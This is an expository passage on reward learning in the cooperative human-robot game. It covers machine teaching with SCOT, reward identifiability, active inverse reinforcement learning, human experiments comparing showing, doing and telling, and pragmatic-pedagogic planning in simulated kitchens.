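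Their own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does not measure volume. It works out which cuts define the rewards that make the human's policy optimal, and then looks for demonstrations that make all of them:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true θ and the feature counts of every action.
2. List the cuts that this policy implies in every state, and remove the redundant ones by linear programming.
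3. Generate routes from each possible starting state and record which of the remaining cuts each one makes.
4. Add the route that makes the most cuts still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random grids of 81 cells with 8 features, using single actions as demonstrations.

| | Actions shown | Wrong actions afterwards | Average reward lost | Computing time |
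|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 568 s |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 s |

The volume method seems more efficient only because it stops too early. Drawing a hundred times as many samples reduced the error but did not remove it.

SCOT does not always find the smallest set of demonstrations. Brown and Niekum call it a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number, but that factor normally describes how many cuts a greedy choice makes with a fixed number of demonstrations. The usual bound on the number needed to make every cut is logarithmic. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves such a bound for a related learner that copies actions instead of inferring rewards. There, the greedy set exceeds the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the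 logarithm of the number of actions. To see how the greedy method can choose too many demonstrations, suppose six cuts are needed and three routes are available: the first makes cuts 1, 2 and 3, the second makes cuts 4, 5 and 6, and the third makes cuts 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method takes the third route first because it makes the most cuts, then needs both of the others to make cuts 3 and 6, although the first two routes alone would have been enough.

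Only a teacher who knows θ can run SCOT, but its output is a benchmark for robots that choose their own questions. On 100 random grids, Brown and Niekum found that a robot did almost as well as SCOT if it asked about the state where its current policy risked the largest loss. A robot that asked about the state where it was least sure of the human's action ended up doing no better than one that asked at random.

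### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

Even a complete set of demonstrations leaves 4.9 per cent of the weights possible in the six-cell grid. Whether the penalty for the grey cell is 3 times or 300 times that for a white one, the human's behaviour from each starting cell is the same. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which rewards remain possible after unlimited data from one environment. Optimal behaviour in every state cannot distinguish between rewards that make the same actions optimal. The robot learns even less if it sees behaviour only in the states on optimal routes, because rewards elsewhere can take almost any value that would not tempt the human away from her route.

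Noisy behaviour reveals more, since the frequency of each mistake shows how much it costs. At β = 1, for example, a human for whom g is −3 would cut through the grey cell from the top right 40 per cent of the time, and one for whom it is −4 only 21 per cent of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that two ambiguities survive even so. One is potential shaping. Give each state a number Φ(s), with 0 for any state that ends the task, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along a whole route the additions cancel:

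Σₜ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀).

Every route from the same start changes by the same amount, so neither the best choice nor the frequency of any mistake changes.

The other ambiguity arises when the reward depends on how an uncertain action turns out. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Rewards of 0 for X and 10 for Y average 5, the same as a reward of 5 for each, so no behaviour in this environment can distinguish the two. In a new environment where X happens nine times in ten, the averages are 1 and 5. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, the learned reward can be wrong by any amount.

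Telling the remaining rewards apart doesn't matter if the robot will face the same choices as the human in the same environment, because the same behaviour is then best under all of them. But in the cooperative game, the robot often has different abilities. In the office game, confusing θ = 0.3 with θ = 0.49 matters only because an even split is a better compromise for the robot than for the human.

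### Changing the situation

More data from the same environment cannot remove these ambiguities, but data from another environment may. If a third row is added to the six-cell grid and the centre cell is blocked, the route around the grey cell from the top right takes six steps. A human with w = −1 and g = −3 then goes through the grey cell, so the robot can infer that g ≥ 3.786w. Combined with the earlier demonstration, this puts the grey cell's penalty between 2.539 and 3.786 times that of a white cell and reduces the share of possible weights from 4.9 to 1.6 per cent. Other layouts could narrow the range further.

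A robot that acts alongside the human can create such situations itself. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study a robot that announces its policy at the start of each episode, after which the human chooses her best response. For example, if the robot controls the doors of a maze, its policy determines the maze she has to walk through. They prove that if the robot could create any environment, there would be one in which her response reveals everything about the reward except its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects the best behaviour. Their rewards depend only on the current state, so the ambiguity about uncertain outcomes does not arise.

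The robot cannot set up this ideal environment, because the right environment depends on the reward it is trying to learn. The cuts can narrow the possibilities to a single answer only if the human is exactly indifferent between some of her options, as she would be in a grid where the detour reduced her reward by exactly as much as the grey cell. But with the same power over its surroundings, the robot can test a guess in one episode. The practical algorithm of Kleine Büning and colleagues needs less control. It picks a random reward function that fits everything the human has done so far, follows the best policy for it, and adds the cuts from her response. Its average regret falls to zero provided that any wrong guess that leads the pair to act badly also has a chance of provoking a response that exposes it.

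In one simulation, the human and the robot moved a cart through a grid of 49 cells to collect three rewards. Only the human knew where the rewards were, and the robot unlocked two doors at each step. Within a few episodes, the robot did much better than one that had seen only the human's response to its first policy. When the human was noisy and the robot saw single routes, watching more routes through the same maze helped, but watching routes through new mazes helped considerably more. These averages come from only 5 and 10 runs, and the simulated human understood each new maze perfectly before she moved.

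Several recent methods choose the situations more deliberately. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select the scenario whose demonstration is expected to give the robot the most information. They ask for whole routes, whereas most earlier methods asked for one action at a time. Their later *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses scenarios to improve the robot's eventual policy. They describe it as the first method for active inverse reinforcement learning from noisy experts to guarantee that the policy will, with high probability, be close to optimal. A teacher who knows θ can also choose among environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends the set-cover idea to this choice. Its method first picks a small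 set of environments that reveal different constraints on the reward, then picks the feedback to give in each.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to infer a reward that carries over to new conditions. Their robot has a fixed list of environments and may request demonstrations in any of them. It measures how informative an environment is by how much a noisily rational expert's behaviour there would change if θ shifted slightly. If a shift in some direction would not change the behaviour, no number of demonstrations in that environment will help the robot estimate θ in that direction. The robot first goes through the whole list in turn until its estimate is reliable enough to judge which environments are informative. After that, it always picks the one where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts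 of θ it is still uncertain about.

After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in the worst of the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes the robot knows how noisy the expert is. If the robot misjudges the noise, or the expert departs from the assumed behaviour for another reason, this adds an error proportional to how suboptimal she is. A human who deliberately takes a worse route to teach the robot would count as suboptimal in this sense.

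## How people teach by showing and by telling

The demonstrations in the previous section came from algorithms or from simulated humans who knew exactly how the robot would learn. Real people don't know this, so researchers need experiments to find out whether they teach as the theory predicts. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared the routes of people asked to do a task with those of people asked to show it to someone who did not know the reward.

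### Showing as a choice of evidence

Ho and colleagues start from an observer who uses IRL and assumes that a noisily rational person is only doing the task. Their teacher chooses a route with this observer in mind:

P_showing(route | R) ∝ P_observing(R | route)^α

Here P_observing(R | route) is the observer's belief in the reward R after seeing the route. At α = 0 the teacher picks routes at random, and as α grows she settles on the route that gives the observer the strongest belief in the true reward. Unlike the human in the cooperative game, this teacher ignores the reward she earns along the way.

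A small invented case shows how showing differs from doing. Orange and purple tiles may each be safe (0) or dangerous (−2), independently and with equal probability. Four equally long routes lead to the goal: one over white tiles only, which everyone knows to be safe, one over an orange tile, one over a purple tile, and one over both. In truth both colours are safe. With β = 1 and α = 1, the model gives:

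| Route | Chance that a doer takes it | Observer's belief that both colours are safe | Chance that a teacher takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| white only | 25% | 0.13 | 10% |
| orange | 25% | 0.29 | 21% |
| purple | 25% | 0.29 | 21% |
| orange and purple | 25% | 0.65 | 48% |

The doer has no reason to prefer any route, but the teacher favours the last one because someone who feared either colour would probably have avoided it. At α = 5, the teacher would take it 96 per cent of the time.

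In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Ho and colleagues told the "do" group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They told the "show" group to show a partner where it was, and paid them according to how well the partner then did. One goal was above and to the right of the start, and another was at the lower right. A person heading for the upper goal could go right or up first, but going right first would look for a while like heading for the lower goal.

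For two of the goals, the researchers counted how many times out of three each person entered from the more informative side. The average was 1.82 for showing and 1.05 for doing (p < 0.001). This is a little surprising, since the partner could see which goal the person finally entered. The model explains the result by assuming that people make mistakes. A doer sometimes ends up at the wrong goal, and a doer who wanted the lower goal is more likely to make that mistake after going right first. People who were showing also swerved more on the way to the lower right goal, which the model did not predict.

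### Eight possible rewards

In the second experiment, people had more to teach. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2), so there were eight possible rewards. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the yellow goal earned 10 points. Sixty people first learned the game under all eight rewards, and the analysis covers 58 of them. Ho and colleagues then told everyone which colours were safe. The "do" group played for points. The "show" group also earned points, but knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid. That person's points would count towards their own bonus, so their incentive was close to that of the human in the cooperative game.

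People in the "do" group took efficient routes to the goal. Those in the "show" group differed from them in three ways:

| | Showing | Doing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of steps on coloured tiles, after the first one | 87% | 82% |
| Average number of returns to a tile already visited | 1.38 | 0.10 |

All three differences had p-values below 0.01. Visiting more of the safe colours resolves more of the uncertainty about which colours are safe, as in the invented case above. If the observer knows that the person is teaching, it also makes the omission of a colour stronger evidence that the colour is unsafe, since a teacher would probably have included cyan, for example, if it were safe.

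Staying on a coloured tile, such as an orange one, is informative when a white tile is within reach. The observer already knows that white is safe, so a person who was unsure about orange or disliked it would have moved to white. If every neighbouring tile were orange, staying on orange would reveal nothing about the colour.

Looping repeats this evidence. Suppose the person can choose at each step between an orange and a white tile that are equally good in other respects. At β = 1 she steps on orange half the time if it is safe and 12 per cent of the time if it is dangerous, so each step onto orange multiplies the odds that it is safe by about 4.2. Starting from even odds, the observer's belief that orange is safe rises to 0.81 after one step, 0.95 after two and 0.99 after three, so further loops add very little.

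To an observer who thinks the person is only doing the task and wants to finish soon, a loop looks like a mistake, but it still gives evidence about orange, because the delay is about as bad under each of the eight rewards and so nearly cancels out in Bayes' rule. A robot that assumed perfect behaviour would give the loop zero probability under every reward and could learn nothing from it. This is another reason for a designer to expect some noise from people who teach.

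Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which looks for the feature weights under which a noisily rational doer would be most likely to take the observed route. The algorithm does not account for teaching, but the weights it recovered were closer to the true ones when it learned from "showing" than from "doing", both for people's routes and for routes generated by the model. Ho and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. They also checked whether people who were showing were just doing the task less carefully, by giving the ordinary planning model whatever noise level fitted best. The teaching model still fitted the "show" group better.

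People gave up almost no reward by showing in this experiment. There was no penalty for safe tiles or extra steps, and the two groups won about the same number of points (p = 0.80). The result is good evidence that people will inform a learner when they lose nothing by it. It does not establish that they will give up reward to do so, as the human in the office game should when θ is 0.49.

Several of the same researchers later wrote *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues), which treats planning and interpreting such a demonstration as two parts of one problem. The demonstrator changes her actions to influence which beliefs and desires an observer attributes to her. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* reuses the tile demonstrations to compare two kinds of robot.

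### Treating every kind of feedback as a choice

People also reveal their goals by picking the better of two options, pushing a robot's arm aside or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one formula for all of these. The robot needs to know which options C the person was choosing from, and what each option means in terms of robot behaviour. They call the second ingredient the grounding, ψ. The person's choice c then has the probability

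P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β · E[r(ξ)]), with the average taken over the routes ξ that ψ assigns to c.

This is noisy rationality again, with the reward of a word or a push defined as the reward of the behaviour it stands for. In a comparison, the person's options are the two routes offered. In a demonstration, they are all the routes she could have taken. In a correction, they are all the ways she could have pushed the robot. The grounding then spreads her push smoothly along the rest of the planned route, keeping its two ends fixed.

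Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves around a rug. A smaller version, invented for this purpose, allows the arithmetic. Crossing the rug is worth +1 or −1 and reaching the goal is worth +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The robot can go round the rug to the goal, go across it to the goal, or stand still. A person who dislikes the rug and wants the robot to reach the goal could respond in several ways, and at β = 1 the robot would conclude:

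| What the person does | Options the robot assumes she had | Belief that the rug is bad | Belief that the goal is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefers "round" in a comparison | round, across | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| demonstrates going round | round, across, stand still | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| pushes the robot round as it is about to cross | round, across | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| tells it to avoid the rug | avoid the rug, cross it, stand still | 0.67 | 0.51 |
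| switches it off as it is about to cross | stand still, across | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The comparison and the correction give no evidence about the goal, because both options end at it. The demonstration gives some evidence on both questions, because the person could also have stood still.

The grounding of the spoken instruction is an even mixture of the two routes that avoid the rug, one of which is to stand still. A robot that never moved would therefore be obeying the literal instruction. The formula makes this reading slightly less likely, because someone who wanted the robot to do nothing could have said so. Jeon and colleagues point out that this is the usual model of how people read more into a remark than its literal meaning. The effect is tiny here, but it grows with β.

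Switching the robot off stops it from crossing the rug but leaves it believing that the goal is probably bad, when the person may only have wanted to prevent an accident. If the robot knows that she could also have pushed it round the rug, it assigns a probability of 0.22 rather than 0.31 to the goal being good. Jeon and colleagues call the choice among kinds of feedback a meta-choice and propose that robots learn from it. The robot can infer the wrong thing if its list of options includes ones the person didn't consider, and someone in a hurry may not have thought of pushing it.

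A robot can also use the formula to decide what to ask for. In the rug example, a demonstration gives 0.26 bits of information about the reward at the start, while a comparison between "round" and "across" gives 0.16. Once the robot knows that the goal is good, the demonstration gives 0.157 bits, slightly less than the comparison's 0.160. Jeon and colleagues found the same order in their simulations, where demonstrations were best while the robot knew little and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning.

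### Instructions and descriptions

"Avoid the rug" is an instruction, which names an action to take. The person could also have given a description, such as "rugs are easily damaged", which gives the value of a feature and applies to other rooms. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies when each kind of remark is more useful.

Their task is to advise someone who picks mushrooms. Each mushroom is green (+2), red (0) or blue (−2), and also spotted (+1), solid (0) or striped (−1), which makes nine kinds with values from 3 to −3. The learner picks one mushroom from each patch of three. The speaker can see the first patch but not the later ones. If the learner will visit H patches in all, the value of a remark u is

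U(u) = (1/H) × U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) × U_future(u).

U_present is the reward the learner can expect in the visible patch after hearing u, and U_future is that expected reward averaged over all 84 possible patches. The horizon H measures how independently the learner will act. At H = 1 only the visible patch counts, and when H is large that patch hardly matters.

Take a patch with a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). The instruction "take the spotted red one" earns 1 here. In later patches, the learner follows it when that kind is present, which happens a third of the time, and otherwise picks at random from mushrooms worth −1/8 on average:

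U_future = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1/8) = 0.25.

A learner who hears a description takes it at face value, assumes that the other features are worth 0 on average, and chooses with noisy rationality at β = 3, the value that Sumers and colleagues use. Average reward per patch then depends on the horizon as follows:

| Remark | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
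| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.77 | **0.67** | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.00 | 0.48 | **0.64** | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.63 | **0.79** | **1.08** |

The best remark changes three times as the number of mushrooms the learner will pick (H) increases. If the learner picks only one, the instruction is best. By H = 4, the speaker should talk about green mushrooms, although there are none in front of her. In the long run, this is more useful than warning about blue, because the learner can look for green mushrooms, while a warning about blue leaves a choice between green and red. In Sumers and colleagues' simulations, instructions also became more useful as patches grew larger, because a single feature less often identifies the best mushroom in a large patch.

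To see whether people adapt in the same way, Sumers and colleagues asked participants to act as guides for tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. Each guide advised 28 tourists, choosing every remark from menus and receiving no feedback. The 99 people who passed the checks gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. Almost everyone used both. Guides preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch and descriptions otherwise. The shift was much clearer between one patch and two (p < 0.001) than between two and four (p = 0.04).

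Participants almost always gave the true value, whereas a speaker who cares only about the learner's reward should sometimes exaggerate. In the example above, a learner told that spotted is worth +2 gives spots more weight and earns 0.81 per patch at H = 2, more than it would earn after any true remark. Because people rarely exaggerate in this way, a robot can take their descriptions more literally than the theory of reward-maximising speakers suggests.

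But a literal learner misses most of the information in instructions. "Take the spotted red one" implies that this mushroom is better than the other two in the patch, which constrains the weights in the same way a demonstration does. Sumers and colleagues built a learner that draws such conclusions and estimates the speaker's horizon at the same time, partly from whether she gave an instruction or a description. With the participants' remarks, it would earn an average of 0.94 in future patches, compared with 0.79 for a literal learner and a maximum of 1.75. All of the gain came from instructions, which were worth 0.42 more on average when interpreted this way. Descriptions were worth 0.07 less, probably because the learner allowed for people exaggerating, which they did not do.

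When the learner can also try mushrooms for itself, one remark helps but leaves most of the learning to experience. Over 25 picks, a learner without advice had a regret of 12.14. A learner that took one remark literally had a regret of 10.23, and one that estimated the horizon when interpreting the remark had a regret of 9.55.

### When words work better than demonstrations

Instead of making either kind of remark, a teacher can show the learner what to do. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, compared showing with telling in a game for pairs of people. The learner had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes worth +1 or −1 without seeing their values. The teacher, who could see the values, then either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner was asked to give the value of each of the eight kinds of object.

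The rule behind the values came in three levels of complexity. In the simplest, a single feature determined whether an object was good. For example, all triangles were good. At the middle level, the good objects might be the filled pink shapes and the hollow blue ones, so neither colour nor filling alone shows whether an object is good. A learner who watches someone collect filled pink shapes may well conclude that pink is good.

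Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners gave more correct answers after messages than after demonstrations, and the gap widened as the rules became more complex. Sumers and colleagues' regression coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with messages for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the middle level and 3.6 times for the hardest. Learners given demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.045).

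A second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested the explanation that language works by naming features. Half of the teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or filling. This made little difference to demonstrations but severely impaired teaching by language, because the teachers had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which were useless in the next level. A person talking to a robot has the same difficulty if the robot's sensors detect different features from the ones she sees. An earlier study, *Show or Tell?* (2020), similarly found that demonstration is robust but unspecific, while language is more precise when it succeeds.

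Precision also had a drawback in the 2020 study. Many teachers who used chat named the most valuable objects right away ("pink circles") but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. Naming pink circles helps with the next few moves, but it is poor advice for a learner who may not find any. In the mushroom model, such a remark is the best choice only when the horizon is short.

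In the 2023 experiments, 1,078 of 1,430 demonstrations, about three quarters, achieved the highest possible score for the level. Most people therefore taught by acting as experts, even though teaching was their only role. They may have chosen the most informative of several equally good routes, as the tile experiment suggests, and some people in the remaining quarter may have given up points to teach. But people usually did not sacrifice reward for information, which bears on the central claim about the cooperative game. Teachers found demonstrating easy while learners found demonstrations hard to interpret, so an expert demonstration shifts work from the teacher to the learner.

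Artificial learners show a similar trade-off. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), neural networks had to invent their own ways of communicating, and demonstrations worked better than language on easy tasks but worse on hard ones. Among people, though, language was at least as good as demonstration even for the simplest rules. One possible reason is that people already know words for colours and shapes, while the networks had to develop a language from nothing.

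### Advice from people who learned the task themselves

The teachers in these experiments had full knowledge of the rewards, and most could send only a few kinds of message. In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), people played unfamiliar video games and then wrote whatever they thought would help the next player, who was either another person or a program that combined the message with its own experience. The program kept candidate sets of rules for the game and used a language model to estimate how likely someone who believed each set would be to write that message. This is the same inference a learner makes from a demonstration, with free text in place of a route.

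Advice reduced the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25, and the number the program needed from 2.5 to 1.25. An agent that relied on the language model alone, without explicit candidate rules, did not learn significantly better with advice. Advice helped most where the rules were hard to guess or there were several hazards, and least where success depended on fast reactions. Warnings were particularly valuable. In four of the games, people and programs that received them died 37 to 67 per cent less often.

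Most of the messages were descriptions, as the mushroom model would predict for a learner who is about to play alone. While 88 per cent of messages explained how the game worked and 74 per cent explained how to lose, only 64 per cent explained how to win, even though messages with detailed information about winning were among the most helpful. People thus often left out the goal, which is the one thing the robot cannot know in the cooperative game. The omission matters less here because players can see when they have won.

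About 11 per cent of the messages contained errors. In one game, a person and a program each received a false warning that green blocks were dangerous, and both avoided the blocks completely for the first three episodes. Other players touched them five times on average in the same period. A wrong warning is hard to correct because the learner stays away from the evidence against it. Colas and colleagues suggest that learners should judge how reliable advice is before they act on it. This is unnecessary in the original game because the human knows θ perfectly.

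The program also learned less from people's messages than from messages written by another copy of itself. This was true even when both kinds of message were based on the same human play, so the difference came from how people wrote. Their messages often included general strategies, remarks about their own feelings and comparisons such as "orange is like terminator". Human readers can use a hint like that, but the program could interpret only statements about the rules.

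## Planning the human's signals and the robot's reading together

A human's actions help a robot learn her goal only if the robot can interpret them. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) gives an example in which a human and a robot make either soup or salad in a simulated kitchen. Both meals need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Soup also needs the tomatoes puréed, while salad needs chopped spinach, which would ruin the soup. Either player can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The human therefore has no action that is useful only for soup, so if she wants soup, she can show it only by leaving the spinach out.

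In the example, the robot starts out believing that the human wants salad. She wants soup, and in her second turn she waits. A literal robot, which assumes that she is simply pursuing the reward, does not work out what she wants. A pragmatic robot sees the same actions but assumes that she chooses them partly to inform it, so it concludes that she wants soup and completes it.

A simplified version shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the robot's belief in soup is 0.25. The human either adds spinach or waits, and the robot then finishes the meal. The right meal earns 1 and the wrong one 0. The literal robot assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe. If she wanted soup, she would wait. If she wanted salad, she could add the spinach or leave it to the robot, so she would wait half the time. After a wait, the belief in soup is

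(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.40,

and the robot adds the spinach. Now suppose instead that the robot intends to purée the tomatoes after a wait, and that the human knows this. Someone who wants salad can no longer afford to wait. A wait can then only come from someone who wants soup, so the belief in soup rises to 1 and puréeing is the right response.

### Stopping the regress

The human needs a belief about what the robot believes to choose her signal, and the robot needs a belief about what she believes to interpret it, which leads to an infinite regress. The coordinator argument of 2016 avoids this regress by assuming that both players are perfectly rational and agree on their policies before play. Fisac and colleagues doubt that either assumption holds for people. They instead look for a fixed point, an approach taken from an account of human teaching by the cognitive scientists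 Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths. At a fixed point, the way of teaching and the way of interpreting each follow from the other, so another round of reasoning about each other changes neither.

Unlike the teacher in that account, the human here informs the robot only as far as this earns the pair more reward.

Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect if the human does aᴴ and the robot does aᴿ in state s, when the robot's belief is b and the true goal is θ. The human sees the robot begin its action before she chooses her own. Three equations then describe the two players. The human chooses with noisy rationality, by long-run value:

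P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).

The robot uses the same probabilities to update its belief:

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) × b(θ).

And it chooses the action aᴿ that maximises the expected value, averaged over the goals it thinks possible and over what the human might do under each:

Σ b(θ) · P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ, θ) · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

The human is pedagogic because Q includes the robot's later actions, which depend on b′. The robot is pragmatic because its belief update accounts for how she chooses. Fisac and colleagues call the result a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. The human cannot actually see b, so under the model she is assumed to estimate it from the robot's behaviour, and her errors are treated as part of the noise in her choices.

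### Solving from the last turn backwards

The value Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next turn:

Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, next aᴴ, next aᴿ; θ)].

No turn follows the last one, so Q there is just the reward, and both players' choices can be calculated directly. One turn earlier, the calculation is circular because Q depends on the robot's next belief, which depends on how likely the human was to choose each action, which depends on Q. The solver has to find choice probabilities that stay the same when it uses them to update the belief, calculate Q, and then recalculate the probabilities. It does this for each state and each belief on a grid, then moves back another turn.

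In the simplified kitchen, the circle is short enough to follow by hand. If we guess that the robot will purée after a wait, then waiting is worth 1 to a human who wants soup and 0 to one who wants salad, while adding spinach is worth 0 and 1 respectively. With β = 5, each human makes the move worth 1 to them with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1) ≈ 0.993. After a wait, the robot's belief in soup is therefore 0.98, so it purées, as we guessed.

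| β | Belief in soup after a wait, if the robot plans to purée | Right meal if it purées after a wait | Right meal if it adds spinach after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 73% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 92% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 99% | 75% |

At β = 1 the guess fails. The human makes so many mistakes that the robot should still bet on salad after a wait.

The last column comes from a different fixed point. If the robot adds spinach after every wait, then whatever the human does, she will fail if she wants soup and succeed if she wants salad. She may as well choose at random in either case, so a wait carries no information and the robot is right to ignore it. At β = 5, both ways of playing are self-consistent, although one produces the right meal far more often. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed point need not be unique.

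### Four recipes

Fisac and colleagues then solved the kitchen with four recipes, starting from a robot that thinks all four equally likely. They compared the joint solution with standard IRL, in which the human acts as an expert and ignores what the robot infers. The pair succeeded in making the right meal this often:

| Human | IRL | Joint solution |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
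| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, neither approach does much better than a pair that picks one of the four recipes at random and cooks it perfectly. At β = 2.5, the joint solution already does about as well as IRL with a human who never makes a mistake. The simulated humans behaved exactly as the solver assumed, so the table gives the gain when the robot's model of the human is right.

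The comparison also changes two things at once, because the human teaches and the robot expects her to. Malik and colleagues varied them separately in a similar kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. When the human taught but sometimes made mistakes, the pair succeeded 97 per cent of the time, whether the robot expected such a teacher or an expert who never made mistakes. Success fell to 75 per cent when the robot expected an expert who sometimes made mistakes. Much of the benefit in this kitchen therefore came from the human's signals, which even a literal robot could use if it expected no mistakes. In the navigation task of 2016, by contrast, a robot learned most from a teacher when it expected some noise. The results probably differ because a single ingredient in the kitchen can rule out a recipe, and a robot that allows for mistakes discounts this evidence.

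### Tomatoes for soup, nothing for a sandwich

Waiting also serves as a signal in a two-recipe example from Malik and colleagues. A sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread. Tomato soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. In each turn, both players can prepare one portion of anything or do nothing. The joint solution runs as follows:

1. The robot prepares meat, which both meals need.
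2. If the human wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she waits.
3. The robot concludes that tomatoes mean soup and a wait means a sandwich.
4. They finish the meal together, with bread and tomatoes for the soup or two portions of bread for the sandwich.

An expert would behave differently in step 2. She would prepare any of the three ingredients if she wanted soup, and meat or bread if she wanted a sandwich, choosing evenly among them. Starting from even odds, the two kinds of robot would conclude:

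| Human's first move | Literal robot's belief in soup | Pragmatic robot's belief in soup |
|---|---|---|
| tomatoes | 1 | 1 |
| bread or meat | 0.40 | does not expect this move |
| nothing | undefined | 0 |

The pragmatic robot can interpret the wait because its model predicts that a human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. The literal robot interprets the human's actions as if the human were cooking alone. Someone cooking alone would never wait, since waiting uses up a turn and produces nothing, so the literal robot assigns a wait zero probability under both recipes.

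If the literal robot allows for noise, it can interpret the wait only as a mistake. Suppose it thinks that a useful ingredient is worth 1 to someone cooking alone, a lost turn 0.95 and an ingredient that spoils the meal 0, with β = 5. It then assigns soup a probability of 0.42 whether the human waits or prepares bread. Waiting therefore tells this robot no more than preparing bread, which she needed anyway.

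With only two recipes, though, the pair could do without this signal. Bread would identify a sandwich just as clearly if both players knew that tomatoes meant soup. If the game lasts two turns, the robot can supply the meat and the one portion of bread that both meals need, and leave the rest to the human. Malik and colleagues also ran larger games with three ingredients and more recipes. The joint solution always produced the right meal, while the IRL solution failed up to half the time.

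A robot that gives meaning to a wait will also misread a human who has merely stopped to answer the phone.

### A smaller search

The coordinator from the original solution has to consider every rule the human could use to map goals to actions, combined with every robot action, so it has |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| options each turn. In a kitchen with two ingredients and three recipes, where each player can prepare either ingredient or nothing, it has 3³ × 3 = 81 options.

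Malik and colleagues found that the planner does not need to try out the human's rules. It works backwards, so by the time it considers a turn it already knows the value of every later plan. Write a robot plan as σ = (aᴿ, v), where aᴿ is the robot's action now and v(aᴴ) is the plan it will follow after the human does aᴴ. Since the human knows θ, her best move against this plan can be read straight off the stored values. The modified Bellman update, which is the step that passes values back from one turn to the one before, is

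V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · V_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ),

with the sum running over the next states s′. The maximum replaces the search through rules. The planner has only |Aᴿ| actions to consider, 3 where it had 81, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. For a noisy human, an average weighted by her choice probabilities replaces the maximum. The same method works for any model in which her choice depends only on her long-run values.

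The update also removes the circular dependence between value and belief, because the plan already fixes what the robot will do after each human action. In the soup-and-salad example, the planner evaluates "purée after a wait" and "add spinach after a wait" given how the human would respond to each, and keeps the better one. At β = 5 it chooses the first, which succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and at β = 1 it chooses the second, which succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

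With two ingredients, exact planning took this long on average:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

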